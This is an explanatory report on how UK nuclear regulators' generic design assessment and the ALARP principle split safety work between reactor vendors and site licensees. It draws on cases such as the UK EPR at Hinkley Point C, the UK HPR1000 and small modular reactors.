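Even a complete envelope gives little information about conditions just beyond its limits, where harm may rise abruptly. For example, the UK HPR1000's door thresholds are 300 mm high, enough to keep out the 216 mm of rain expected in the worst hour. The worst 24 hours would bring 302 mm, which would rise just above the thresholds if none of it drained away. ONR accepted this because the licensee will slope the ground away from the buildings and install drains. For earthquakes, GNSL tested a sample of buildings at one and a half times the design value and found no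 sudden loss of safety.

### The cost of designing for the worst site

An operator on a mild site pays for protection it will probably never need. Wind pressure on a building rises with the square of the wind speed, so the UK HPR1000's design wind speed implies more than three times the pressure of the strongest gust in the envelope. The extra strength does give the plant more protection against unexpected conditions. ONR called GNSL's habit of choosing the more severe value "commendable" but warned that it could lead to an overly conservative design that needs more engineering and costs more.

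GNSL did not follow this habit for rainfall. The Chinese plant was designed for 1,320 mm in 24 hours. GNSL later revised that figure to 871 mm, which was still almost three times the British envelope value. GNSL used the British value instead, and ONR agreed that designing for the Chinese rainfall would probably be "grossly disproportionate". GNSL also replaced a seawater temperature of 38 °C, based on conditions in southern China, with 33.5 °C. The ALARP test therefore also gives a vendor a reason not to make the envelope as severe as possible.

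### Why not use the real site?

ONR advises vendors to be cautious about using data from a site they already have in mind, for three reasons. The operator will probably not have studied the site to the standard that a nuclear safety case requires, so the figures may change. Using them directly can also remove the margin that a more cautious value would provide. Finally, the assessment may be much less useful to another company that later wants to build the same design elsewhere.

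Optimistic values can also lead to expensive redesign. In earlier assessments, vendors struggled to design ventilation systems for the high air temperature in the envelope, and some had to change their designs late, even after work on a specific site had begun. ONR now compares a vendor's values with those from previous assessments and closely examines any that are less severe. In its recent assessment of the BWRX-300, one of ONR's main lines of inquiry was whether the envelope was likely to cover British sites.

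ONR wants vendors to take real sites into account. Early in the UK HPR1000 assessment, it asked GNSL to revisit its envelope as new data arrived from Bradwell, so that the design would still cover the conditions there.

If a real site lies inside the envelope, ONR expects its licensing assessment to take less time. The licensee still has to prove that the site is inside. After assessing the UK ABWR, for instance, ONR told the future licensee to check whether the envelope's earthquake definitions covered the actual site. If a site lies outside the envelope, the applicant must show that the plant would still be acceptable there, which may require more analysis or a partial redesign.

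The UK HPR1000 envelope excludes hard rock, although the Chinese reference plant stands on it. ONR saw the reference plant as good reason to think that a licensee could adapt the UK design to hard rock, but the licensee would have to do the analysis and might need to modify the plant. ONR thought it unreasonable to expect a generic design to withstand an active fault breaking the surface beneath it, and would rule out such a site.

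### Making the site matter less

A vendor can also design the plant so that fewer of its parts depend on the site. The Rolls-Royce small modular reactor will have aseismic bearings between the foundations and the buildings that contain the reactor and its main safety systems. During an earthquake, the bearings absorb energy and pass only some of the ground's motion to the buildings.

The bearings greatly reduce how much of the local ground motion reaches the buildings and the equipment inside them, so Rolls-Royce can use much the same reactor building on different sites and adjust the foundations and bearings. This matters because the company plans to make most of the plant in factories and to build it both at Wylfa and near Temelín in the Czech Republic.

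With the bearings, the safety case still depends on the site, but information about the site affects fewer parts of the design. The building can slide further relative to the ground, so pipes and cables that cross the gap must be able to flex. Isolation also tends to work less well on soft ground, which shakes more slowly.

The construction company Skanska has built a prototype of the pedestal that supports a bearing, according to World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026). Building it showed that Skanska could make the pedestal in a factory, but did not test how the reactor would behave in an earthquake.

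### A safety case with neither a site nor a finished design

Britain plans to bury its more hazardous radioactive waste deep underground in a geological disposal facility. Radioactive Waste Management (RWM), the public company then responsible for the project, wrote generic safety cases for it before anyone had chosen a site or settled the design. The cases covered transporting the waste, operating the facility and protecting people after it closes.

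RWM could not rely on an envelope as a reactor vendor does, because the rock around buried waste is one of the barriers that contain it, whereas the rock at a reactor site mainly affects the loads on the buildings. RWM considered strong rock, weaker sedimentary rock and evaporites such as rock salt, and none of these is simply a worst case that covers the others. ONR and the Environment Agency reviewed this work in the agency's *Pre-application advice and scrutiny of Radioactive Waste Management Limited* (2018) and noted that a safety case for evaporites would probably rest on significantly different analysis and claims, which RWM had barely discussed.

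Radioactive Waste Management's *Generic Operational Safety Case* (2016) described the facility as a sequence of tasks, such as receiving a waste package and moving it underground, and identified what could go wrong at each stage. The company looked for protective measures already used in similar industries and, on that basis, claimed that it could control every hazard by credible and feasible means. It did not claim that the facility would be acceptable in its final form or that the document would satisfy a nuclear site licence.

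The regulators found no fundamental issue that would prevent RWM from making an adequate safety case later. But they said the 2016 documents were "not a safety case in the conventional sense", because they mainly explained how RWM intended to make one after finding a site. The regulators could not fully evaluate many aspects without a site and specific designs. They gave advice but made no regulatory decision. RWM had not identified which parts of its work it would carry into a later case.

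The generic work was still immediately useful because companies were already packaging waste and RWM used its assumptions about the future facility to advise them whether it could accept their packages.

The regulators also did not accept the lack of a site as an excuse for every gap. RWM had no fire protection strategy, which they considered a significant shortfall even at this early stage. They feared RWM would miss the chance to reduce fire risk to ALARP through the engineering of the facility itself, and raised a Regulatory Issue requiring it to produce a credible strategy.

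## How the ALARP demonstration is divided between designer and licensee

A generic site envelope lets a vendor show that its plant would withstand the conditions at many sites. The ALARP duty also requires comparing the plant with a safer version. The benefit of the safer version can depend on the site and the operator, and its cost can depend on how late someone requests it. The vendor makes as much of this comparison as it can, and the licensee, which bears the legal duty, must complete it.

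### "Capable of being reduced"

In its 2024 guidance to vendors, ONR says it will consider whether risks "are reduced, or are capable of being reduced, to ALARP". A vendor can claim that the risk from a part of the design is already ALARP if it has finished that part and gathered the evidence. Otherwise, it can claim only that the licensee will be able to reduce the risk to ALARP.

The phrase "capable of being reduced" makes sense only as a claim that the licensee can do the remaining work without undoing the design ONR accepts. Read literally, it would require almost nothing of a vendor, because engineers could make nearly any reactor safer by redesigning it. ONR excludes that reading by withholding a full DAC while any significant problem remains and by asking, elsewhere in the same guidance, for enough information to demonstrate that risks "have been reduced to ALARP".

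Some of the licensee's work is proof, such as testing the backup generators it buys. Other work involves a choice, such as how high above the ground to place the generators once the licensee knows the flood height. For that choice, the vendor would need to show that the building leaves room to raise them. If the design put them in a basement, the licensee might have to redesign the building to move them, and the vendor's claim would be weak.

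The claim can also go out of date, because changes cost more once the plant is built. A measure may be reasonably practicable when the vendor makes its claim, but its cost may be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk by the time the licensee considers it.

### What the vendor has to show

Most of the vendor's demonstration is based on relevant good practice. The vendor has to follow suitable engineering codes, identify accepted methods for its calculations and show that it used them. If standards have changed since it designed the plant, ONR expects it to consider the changes. The vendor also has to use risk assessment to look for weaknesses that the codes might not cover, and to show that safety does not depend too heavily on a few features.

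Where good practice does not settle a question, the vendor has to compare options. ONR expects the vendor's procedures for new design work to require this comparison and to lead to the reasonably practicable option with the greatest safety benefit. Under the ONR guide to ALARP, the comparison should start with the safest option and include partial measures and combinations of measures. The vendor should record which options it rejected and why.

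The guide ranks eliminating a hazard above reducing it, and reducing it above controlling it. For example, replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that does not burn is better than installing sprinklers. The vendor is usually better placed than the licensee to eliminate a hazard, because doing so often means changing the basic design.

Many of the most important design choices predate GDA. The vendor may have made them without thinking about ALARP, or inherited them from plants that have run for decades. ONR asks the vendor to explain how it made the significant choices, what it took into account, and why the result is consistent with ALARP, but does not expect the vendor to repeat all the earlier work.

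GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Preliminary Safety Report (PSR) Chapter 27* (2025) does this for the company's small boiling water reactor, its tenth generation of the type. Many earlier models pumped water through the core, but in the BWRX-300 the water circulates naturally, so the plant has fewer pumps, pipes and valves to fail or maintain. Valves attached directly to the reactor vessel can quickly shut off a broken pipe.

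GE Hitachi argues that such changes brought the design closer to one it could demonstrate to be ALARP. The claim is suitably modest, since a reactor can be safer than all its predecessors and still lack a reasonably practicable improvement. The company can use this history to explain the design, but it still has to ask what more it could do.

### The three-phase plan for the BWRX-300

GE Hitachi planned to answer that question in three phases. In Phase 1 it would review the whole design against good practice, operating experience and the results of its risk analysis. It would enter each possible shortfall in a register and rank it by importance to safety and by how hard it would be to fix.

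In Phase 2 the company develops and compares options for addressing the shortfalls, and checks how each would affect the environment and security. Safety, environmental and security aims can conflict. For example, one way of managing spent fuel might reduce discharges and the public's radiation dose but increase the dose to workers. A board of the company's principal engineers considers the larger design changes.

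In Phase 3, the company reviews the plant as a whole, asking whether any reasonably practicable improvement remains and whether one risk dominates the others. It then updates the design reference and returns to Phase 1.

The company expected to complete only the first round of Phase 1 within GDA. It planned no detailed Phase 2 work, and for Phase 3 it would provide a statement of confidence and a plan for later. It did not claim it would reach a "final" ALARP position. It also intended to make no design changes beyond the design reference during the assessment, and to track any later changes through site-specific licensing.

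This was consistent with the two-step GDA that GE Hitachi sought, because by the end of Step 2 a vendor has to show only that its design is likely to reduce risks to ALARP. But the plan leaves most decisions about whether a particular improvement would be grossly disproportionate until after GDA. Until then, the regulators can examine the company's list of possible improvements and its method for judging them, but not most of the judgements. GE Hitachi itself says that changing parts after they are built takes longer and costs more, which is a reason to make those judgements early.

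Future operators have some influence over these later decisions before the design is fixed. A working group of GE Hitachi and prospective BWRX-300 owners reviews any decision that would significantly affect the cost or scope of the standard plant. It also approves the standard design and how it connects to site-specific features. However, a measure that mainly benefits one site may be hard to justify to a group that wants a standard plant.

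### Six grounds for an assessment finding

When ONR completes a full, three-step assessment, it lists the remaining matters and turns the more significant ones into assessment findings for the future licensee. It generally raises a finding only if the generic case is sufficient but the licensee will need to supply further evidence. At least one of six grounds must also apply.

ONR lists the grounds without giving examples, so most of the examples below are illustrations, some using the backup generators. The organisational example is a real environmental protection finding on the UK HPR1000, from the Environment Agency's *Generic design assessment of new nuclear power plants* (2022).

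| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| The answer requires information about the site | How high flood water could rise around the generator building |
| The answer depends on the licensee's design choices | Whether two reactors will share one store of generator fuel |
| The matter concerns the operator's own features or choices | The detailed instructions for controlling the chemistry of the reactor's cooling water |
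| The licensee must make organisational choices | The future operator must set up arrangements for managing the commitments, findings, requirements and assumptions it inherits from GDA |
| The plant must reach some stage of construction or commissioning | Whether the installed generators start fast enough when the grid supply fails |
| The answer needs more design detail than ONR can reasonably expect in GDA | The wiring of the control panel on the generator that the licensee buys |

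ONR uses an assessment finding to tell the licensee early what it will have to do. The licensee must resolve the matter during detailed design, procurement, construction or commissioning, and ONR monitors its progress.

Some findings ask only for facts, such as a test result. Others leave the licensee a choice, and the licensee may then need to make its own ALARP comparison. For example, if the generators at two reactors share a fuel store, one contaminated delivery could disable both sets. The licensee would have to consider whether separate stores were reasonably practicable, which the vendor could not do when designing a single reactor.

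Requiring a sufficient generic case should stop a vendor from passing a weak design to the licensee as though only the paperwork were unfinished. How well this works depends on ONR's judgement of what a vendor can reasonably provide before anyone has bought the equipment.

In a two-step assessment such as the BWRX-300's, ONR records shortfalls as Regulatory Observations or Regulatory Issues, not as assessment findings. It tries to agree a plan for resolving each one, and the licensee inherits any that remain open.

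### Handing over the assumptions

A generic safety case depends on things that nobody has done yet. The designer may assume that staff will deliver more fuel to the generators within a day, require each generator to start within a set time, or commit someone to further analysis once the detailed design exists. If the licensee never learns of these conditions, it could build exactly the plant that ONR accepted and still run it outside its safety case.

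ONR therefore expects the vendor to train its authors to recognise assumptions, requirements and commitments as they write. The vendor gives each one a unique reference, grades it by importance to safety and combines them into one consistent set. It also uses a "commitment capture log" to track each promise to the regulators until it has kept it.

The vendor must also identify where the licensee will implement each item. The time allowed for delivering fuel might go into an emergency procedure, and the start-up time into a commissioning test. Other items would go into operating rules, maintenance schedules or staff training. ONR examines the vendor's arrangements in Step 1 and checks in later steps that the vendor is using them. By the end of the assessment, the vendor must include the complete set of items in its consolidated documents.

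Vendors have found this difficult. In 2015, during the UK ABWR assessment, ONR raised a Regulatory Observation about Hitachi-GE's arrangements to ensure that a future operator could meet the safety case in practice.

In July 2019, inspectors from ONR and the Environment Agency found a similar problem when they visited China General Nuclear, which was developing the UK HPR1000 for GNSL. According to the Environment Agency, the company's log of commitments was incomplete. When the inspectors returned in October, the company had improved its procedures, but the inspectors advised it to add unique references and to link each commitment to the documents it affected. They also wanted it to formally record any design change it was leaving to the licensing stage. By the end of the assessment, the agency considered the arrangements for handing information to a licensee adequate.

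A licensee could keep a complete log without understanding the safety case or being able to do what the case assumes. ONR examines both during licensing, when it assesses how well the applicant understands the case and takes responsibility for it. ONR also encourages vendors to involve operators during GDA, but it cannot require this because a vendor may not yet have a customer. An operator might warn that its staff could not deliver fuel within a day after a severe storm, at a stage when the vendor can still change the design to include larger tanks.

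### An invented example: one measure at two sites

The figures in this example are invented. A vendor is considering a safety measure that would cost £30 million per plant if included in the design and £90 million if added to a finished plant. It would avert 0.5 expected deaths over the life of a plant at site A, and 3 at site B, where more people live nearby.

Suppose that each prevented death is worth £2 million and that a cost becomes grossly disproportionate when it exceeds ten times the benefit. The most that the ALARP test could require a company to spend is then:

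limit = 10 × £2 million × expected deaths averted

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths averted | 0.5 | 3 |
| Value of the benefit | £1 million | £6 million |
| Limit | £10 million | £60 million |
| Decision at the design stage, cost £30 million | May refuse | Must adopt |
| Decision after construction, cost £90 million | May refuse | May refuse |

At site A the company may refuse the measure no matter when it decides. At site B the answer depends on when the company decides, although the danger to people nearby is the same either way. If nobody considers site B until the plant is finished, its neighbours lose a measure that the ALARP test would have required earlier. On these figures, the outcome depends on timing wherever the measure would avert between 1.5 and 4.5 deaths.

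Whether the company must adopt the measure also depends on the factor, and ten is only what John Locke suggested for higher risks to the public. With a factor of three, the most he suggested for workers, the limit at site B would be £18 million and the company could refuse the measure even at the design stage. It would have to adopt the measure at that stage if the factor were above five, and later only if the factor were above fifteen.

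The site the vendor assumes therefore affects what the eventual licensee must pay for. If the vendor assumes a population like site B's, it will include the measure, and a plant at site A will have it too, at a cost of £30 million for a benefit worth £1 million. If it assumes a population like site A's, it can properly leave the measure out, and the licensee at site B may find out too late that its site warrants the measure.

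The vendor could also leave space and connections so that the measure can be added later. Suppose this would cost £5 million and reduce the cost of adding the measure later from £90 million to £40 million. The licensee at site B would then have to install it, because £40 million is below the limit of £60 million. The owner of a plant at site A would have spent £5 million on space and connections it never used.

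A company could not refuse the measure on this arithmetic alone. Under the ONR guide, cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk, and it cannot justify rejecting relevant good practice unless the alternative is at least as good. If the full measure is not reasonably practicable, the company still has to consider partial measures. If it does the work during a planned shutdown, it can count lost profit only for the time the work adds. Under the guide, companies on major projects should also compare options repeatedly as the design matures. This should bring site B into the discussion earlier, if someone has proposed building there.

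### When separate judgements work

The vendor can decide whether a measure is required without knowing its exact benefit at every site, as long as the answer would be the same at all of them. If A and B are the two extremes, a measure with the same benefits would be required at both if it cost £5 million and at neither if it cost £70 million. If it cost between £10 million and £60 million, the vendor would need to know more about where the plant will stand.

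A vendor that rejects a measure at the most dangerous site in the envelope can apply that decision to every other site only if the measure would do the most good there and cost no less elsewhere. For example, a two-metre flood wall might do almost nothing on a coast where the worst flood reaches four metres, yet keep out every flood on a coast where the worst reaches one and a half. The wall's failure at the first site would be no reason to reject it at the second.

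Design measures and site measures can also affect each other's benefits. In another invented case, a plant would cause 4 expected deaths over its life. A design change would halve the chance of a radioactive release, and better evacuation arrangements would halve the deaths if a release happened. Each would cost £35 million. Either measure alone would avert 2 deaths, which gives a spending limit of £40 million, so a company that had adopted neither would have to adopt one. The other would then avert only 1 more death, with a limit of £20 million, so the company could refuse it. The plant gets the design change if the vendor decides first, but may get the evacuation arrangements if the vendor leaves the decision to the licensee.

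A vendor and a licensee can safely make separate ALARP judgements when neither's measures change the cost or benefit of the other's, and when the vendor's judgement would hold at every site in the generic site envelope. Better protection for workers handling fuel inside the plant might meet these conditions, because its benefit hardly depends on who lives nearby. A filter that reduces releases to the surrounding area might not, because its benefit depends more on the local population.

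If the two sets of measures interact, the companies have to consider them together while the vendor can still change the design. In reactor chemistry, for example, the vendor chooses the metals and the licensee's staff control the water that flows over them, so corrosion depends on both. ONR expects the vendor's case to reduce risk through both, and does not want good water chemistry to make up for a poor choice of metal.

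### Targets for a whole site

A vendor's calculations cover its own plant, but ONR applies two of its nine groups of numerical targets, those for an individual's risk of dying in an accident, to the combined risk from all the facilities on a site. If a reactor adds 4 in 10 million a year to the risk of the most exposed neighbour, it is below ONR's lower benchmark of 1 in a million, but three such reactors close together would add 12 in 10 million and exceed it.

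The vendor can report how much one reactor would add to the site's total, but only the licensee can calculate that total, because only it knows how many reactors it will build and what else will be on the site. ONR would pay closer attention if the total exceeded the lower benchmark. In its guide, ONR also expects companies to consider the overall risk of a facility or site when they decide what is reasonably practicable.

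### Security, where ALARP does not apply

The vendor and the licensee also divide the security work, although ONR does not apply the ALARP test to it. The vendor's generic security report identifies what an attacker might steal or sabotage and how strong the protection must be. The licensee uses this report to write a security plan for the real site, and ONR must approve the plan. Both companies can still draw on good practice, because the ONR guide allows this for goal-setting duties outside safety.

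Safety and security can also conflict. An extra door might help workers escape a fire but give an intruder another way in. GE Hitachi plans to look for such conflicts whenever it compares safety options and to involve the relevant experts. ONR treats security law as a constraint on that comparison, so the company could add the door only if it still met the security requirements.

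## What happened when generic designs met real sites

### Four completed assessments, one design under construction

Four reactor designs have been through the whole of GDA, and only one of them is under construction in Britain. ONR's predecessor began GDA with four designs in July 2007, but two soon dropped out. The other two took more than four years to finish the detailed assessment, longer than planned. ONR admitted to "teething" problems in its *Summary of the detailed design assessment* (2011). It had been short of staff, had spread them across four designs, and had found it hard to get vendors to understand what a British safety case required.

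| Design | Vendor | Year assessment began | GDA issues open at interim DAC | DAC | Reactors under way in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | EDF and AREVA | 2007 | 31 | December 2012 | Two at Hinkley Point C, two at Sizewell C |
| AP1000 | Westinghouse | 2007 | 51 | March 2017 | None |
| UK ABWR | Hitachi-GE | 2013 | No interim DAC | December 2017 | None |
| UK HPR1000 | GNSL | 2017 | No interim DAC | February 2022 | None |

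The other three projects stopped for financial and political reasons after ONR had accepted their designs. In 2018 Toshiba, Westinghouse's former owner, gave up its plan to build AP1000s at Moorside in Cumbria. Hitachi withdrew from Wylfa in 2020 after failing to agree terms with the government, and the Bradwell project stalled as Britain's relations with China worsened.

The number of issues is a poor basis for ranking the designs, because some issues needed only missing paperwork and others required design changes. ONR had asked for studies of how the UK EPR would withstand burst pipes and flying debris, and EDF and AREVA closed that issue mainly by supplying the studies for Flamanville 3, the French plant on which they had based the design. Another issue, about the systems that cool and power the safety equipment, led them to add a storey to two buildings. The dates are just as hard to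 compare, because Westinghouse stopped work after its interim DAC and resumed only in 2014, when it had a British customer.

The number of assessment findings, the matters ONR passes to the licensee, is also a poor measure of how complete a design is. ONR raised 243 on the UK HPR1000. A member of the public, not ONR, put the number for the UK EPR at 724, in a request for information that appears in ONR's *EPR being built at Hinkley Point C* (2024). Even if that figure is right, it does not show that the UK HPR1000 was three times as complete. ONR's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012) explains that ONR would have raised most of the UK EPR findings during site licensing anyway, and that raising them early gave the licensee more time. A longer list can therefore be more useful to the licensee.

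### The backup without software

A reactor's control and instrumentation systems let operators run the plant from the control room. They also act automatically when something goes wrong, for example by shutting the reactor down. In the UK EPR design that EDF and AREVA first submitted, all of these systems ran on software. The design relied on two computer-based systems so that if one failed, the other could still stop an accident.

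ONR objected that the two were not independent enough. The same company had originally developed both technologies, so both might contain the same error, and the systems had many connections through which a fault in one could affect the other. The chance that both fail when needed is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the first system fails once in 10,000 demands and the second once in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, they fail together once in 10 million demands. But if one in ten of the first system's failures comes from an error that the second shares, they fail together about once in 100,000 demands, which is 100 times as often. Testing each system separately would not reveal the difference. ONR thought EDF and AREVA had claimed such high reliability for the computers that they would find it very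 difficult to prove.

During the third of the four steps GDA then had, ONR raised a Regulatory Issue, its most serious kind of challenge. The Finnish and French regulators had found the same weakness in their countries' versions of the EPR, and the three regulators published a joint statement in 2009. ONR suggested a hardwired backup as a possible solution. EDF and AREVA then added the Non-Computerised Safety System, which uses fairly simple electronics and no software, and would take over the essential safety functions if the computers failed completely.

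After adding the backup to the design, EDF and AREVA still had to justify it. ONR made this one of the 31 GDA issues, and the companies answered with 24 documents. The documents listed each function of the backup, the faults it would respond to and the standards its makers would follow, and gave preliminary figures for its speed and reliability. ONR accepted these partly because AREVA already used the underlying technology elsewhere. The licensee would have to complete the safety case once the manufacturer had tested the first system in the factory.

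The best evidence that the change was cheaper at this stage comes from comparing the three countries' plants. In a review of its own influence on the design, ONR (2024) noted that Olkiluoto 3 in Finland already had a hardwired backup, and took this as a sign that the effort was not disproportionate. Flamanville 3 was further advanced when the regulators made their joint statement, and EDF duplicated some safety functions there between the two existing computer systems instead of adding a third.

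A late change would have been difficult because the backup needs room and cooling, and both affect the building. In 2012 nobody had poured concrete for a British EPR's reactor buildings, so the designers could still make space. They could also budget and schedule the equipment before ordering anything. Neither EDF nor ONR has published the backup's cost or an estimate of what adding it later would have cost. ONR accepts that the work took more effort than EDF and AREVA expected when they agreed to it.

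The system has since become useful against cyberattacks too, because an attacker cannot disable hardwired electronics by hacking the plant's computers. ONR argues that this alone would now be a compelling reason to have it, but the original comparison of cost and risk did not include this benefit.

### What Hinkley Point C had to add and redo

NNB GenCo, the EDF company that is building Hinkley Point C in Somerset, received its site licence on 26 November 2012. ONR issued the DAC 17 days later. Site licensing and design assessment had overlapped, and NNB GenCo had worked with EDF and AREVA on the last GDA issues so that the answers would suit its construction plans.

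The licence did not allow NNB GenCo to start building the reactors. ONR gives permission in stages, and its *Hinkley Point C* (2016) explains that ONR can set a "hold point" at any stage, where work stops until ONR agrees to let it continue. NNB GenCo poured the first concrete for a reactor building in December 2018, six years after the DAC.

Some of the work in between was new because GDA had left it out. ONR had examined only the nuclear island, the buildings in and around the reactor. It had not considered the thickness of the concrete raft beneath them, the foundations of other buildings, or structures such as the pump house that draws in seawater. NNB GenCo had to design these for the ground and coast at Hinkley Point.

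The ventilation is more revealing because GDA had covered it. Safety equipment fails if it overheats, and ONR had found that EDF and AREVA could not show what would happen if the cooling for that equipment stopped working. In 2012 the companies proposed upgrading the ventilation and adding a storey to two of the four safeguard buildings, which house much of the safety equipment. ONR accepted this and left the detailed design to the site stage. Three years later, NNB GenCo set up a task force to find a conceptual solution.

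By then the problem had grown. Other changes had added equipment that gave off heat, and the number of protection system cabinets had doubled from 18 to 36. New calculations had to account for extreme air temperatures at Hinkley Point and climate change. NNB GenCo added separate backup systems, rearranged the buildings and looked for different equipment. ONR acknowledges that upgrading the ventilation to the highest safety class may have ruled out some existing suppliers. So NNB GenCo had assurance from the DAC that ONR would accept an improved ventilation system, but it still had to work out how to build one.

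GDA can leave a design choice unsettled, as it did with the insulation. EDF and AREVA proposed to wrap the main reactor components in fibrous material. If a pipe burst, the escaping steam and water could tear off fibres and block the filters through which cooling water returns to the core. ONR pointed out that Sizewell B had largely avoided this problem by using metal foil. EDF and AREVA were testing their filters and expected to resolve the matter. ONR issued the DAC even though the companies had not shown that fibre reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable.

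After GDA, NNB GenCo chose metal insulation, first for part of the plant and then for almost all of it. It submitted the formal design change in 2020, when construction was well under way. Metal insulation takes up more room, so the company had to move other equipment. It also had to change the filters and retest the pumps, because the test results from Flamanville no longer applied. NNB GenCo told ONR that it could manage the effect on construction, but has since described the change as a multi-year recovery project. EDF has adopted a similar solution for the EPR2, its next French design.

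The design has continued to change as the plant nears completion. In June 2026 ONR inspected how NNB GenCo identifies and tracks changes during installation and commissioning, and rated this work Green (ONR, *Hinkley Point C*, 2026).

### The claim of 7,000 changes

In January 2024, NNB GenCo announced that Hinkley Point C would cost more and take longer than planned. It told local residents in a newsletter that it had substantially adapted the design to British regulations, with "7,000 design changes, adding 35% more steel and 25% more concrete". Newspapers then reported that ONR had forced the company to make all 7,000 changes, although NNB GenCo had not blamed ONR by name.

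ONR replied in its *Hinkley Point C project update* (2024), published that month, that by 2012 only a few significant changes had been made for British regulations. It attributed later changes to Fukushima, international expectations and experience on other EPR projects. In October, ONR published its longer review of the claim, produced with NNB GenCo's help.

ONR could not obtain a list of the 7,000 changes. It believes about 5,000 date from the basic design work of 2014 to 2018 and another 2,000 from the detailed design in 2019. NNB GenCo had classed 7% of the 2019 changes, or about 140, as significant, but that class includes expensive changes unrelated to nuclear safety. Nobody has produced a similar breakdown of the first 5,000.

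EDF and AREVA made 82 design changes during GDA. They proposed 28 by the end of the detailed assessment and 54 while closing the 31 issues. Some came from experience on other EPR projects or from Fukushima, and others from ONR's questions.

GDA may have caused more than the roughly 1% of changes implied by dividing 82 by 7,000, because one change on paper in 2012 could lead to many more once engineers drew the rooms, cables and pipes. The backup system, for example, was a single decision that needed space, cooling and equipment, and each of these may have led to further entries in NNB GenCo's records. Without the full list, nobody can trace how many of the 7,000 changes began in GDA.

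The types of change are easier to trace. When ONR asked NNB GenCo which changes it attributed to ONR's regulation, the company named six groups: control software, the classification of safety systems, ventilation, insulation, concrete, and components such as the reactor vessel whose failure nothing could contain. ONR agreed that all of these except the concrete changes originated in GDA. It disagreed mainly about whether the changes were excessive, and pointed out that other regulators had sometimes asked for similar ones.

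The evidence on concrete favours ONR. NNB GenCo told the reviewers that the main building contract, which excludes the marine works, needed about 21% more concrete than the 2010 estimate. ONR estimated that the buildings enlarged by changes agreed in GDA accounted for less than 5%. It attributed much of the rest to foundations for different ground, new buildings for the site and improvements that NNB GenCo chose to make. However, ONR could not make a like-for-like comparison with Flamanville, and it was reviewing its own work.

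ONR also relied on the fact that neither the vendors nor NNB GenCo ever argued that a change was grossly disproportionate. The law allowed that defence, and it could have succeeded if they had used it, since a company may find it cheaper to comply than to argue with its regulator for months.

### What Sizewell C can copy

EDF and the British government are leading a project to build two more EPRs at Sizewell C in Suffolk, copying the Hinkley Point C design as far as the site allows. ONR granted the site licence in May 2024. The UK EPR's DAC had expired in December 2022, after ten years, so Hinkley Point C's detailed design and safety case are now more useful to Sizewell C than the generic documents.

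Sizewell C can reuse the backup system, the metal insulation, the new ventilation layout and the extra barriers around the spent fuel pool. It can also reuse much of the equipment evidence if it buys the same models from the same suppliers. None of this depends heavily on the site's ground or coast, and NNB GenCo has already done the expensive work of turning agreed principles into drawings.

Sizewell needs different foundations from Hinkley Point because its ground is much softer. The licensee also has to design its own sea defences, seawater tunnels and emergency arrangements. It must check even the parts it copies against local conditions, such as the highest summer temperature the ventilation has to allow for.

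Copying also affects the ALARP judgement. Improving a repeated design means paying for new drawings and tests and losing uniformity, all of which a company can count as part of its sacrifice. A measure that was reasonably practicable for the first plant may be harder to justify for the second if the first did not include it. But problems that builders discovered at Hinkley Point will cost less to avoid at Sizewell.

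### Sites chosen before the assessment ends

The intended order was design first and site later, but the two overlapped at Hinkley Point C, and newer projects depart further from that order.

GE Hitachi's BWRX-300 and Holtec's SMR-300 both stopped after Step 2 without a DAC, which leaves the detailed assessment until an operator has a site. Holtec and its partners, including EDF, have already named one, the former coal-fired power station at Cottam in Nottinghamshire. Stopping early saves the vendor from paying for a detailed generic assessment before it has a customer. But regulators will raise the detailed questions closer to construction, when changes like those to the UK EPR's control systems cost more.

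Rolls-Royce SMR chose the full assessment, and ONR began the last step in July 2024. Design work for the company's first British site, at Wylfa in north Wales, started in April 2026, before ONR had issued a DAC. If ONR required a late change to the standard plant, engineers might have to revise the Wylfa drawings too. But they can also tell the generic designers early if something about the site does not suit the plant.

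X-energy already intended Hartlepool to be its first site when the government asked regulators to assess the Xe-100 in September 2026, so the company will not get the regulators' judgement on the design before choosing a site.

### The Taskforce's criticism of ALARP

In 2025 the Prime Minister asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and put much of the blame on regulation. He thought ALARP could work well if companies and regulators applied it sensibly, and did not propose abandoning it.

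Fingleton argued that relevant good practice is often treated as a list of requirements. If a company adds a feature to satisfy one inspector, the next may regard it as normal, so standards rise even though the risk has not increased. He suggested that companies and regulators should agree at the start of a project which practices are relevant, and keep to that agreement.

His clearest example comes from the GDA of the UK ABWR. Hitachi-GE had put the pool for used fuel high in the reactor building, as is standard for this type of reactor. According to the Taskforce, some inspectors objected because Sizewell B, a different type, limited the height of certain lifts to 30 centimetres. One alternative was a ramp that would have needed a 230-metre-long structure. ONR eventually accepted the original design after a long and expensive dispute.

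In a second example, Hitachi-GE added filters to the UK ABWR's ventilation. The Taskforce said they reduced emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. But routine emissions fall mainly under the Environment Agency's "best available techniques" test, so the example may reflect environmental regulation more than ALARP. Outsiders cannot check either account because the Taskforce did not publish the evidence behind its case studies, partly to let people speak openly.

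The Taskforce also criticised the benchmark of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people outside a site in normal operation. ONR had derived it by dividing a risk of death of 1 in a million a year by the estimated risk of fatal cancer from radiation, 5% per sievert:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 millisieverts

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. Fingleton thought a target of less than a hundredth of that was far too cautious, especially as scientists are unsure how harmful such small doses are. ONR uses this benchmark to direct its inspectors' effort, not as a limit, but the Taskforce objected that companies treat it as a target.

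Fingleton found that many companies add a safety measure because they expect this to take less effort than persuading ONR it is unnecessary. This is a plausible reason why nobody made a gross disproportion argument at Hinkley Point C. He contrasted such companies with the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. It argued for less demanding earthquake protection on a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

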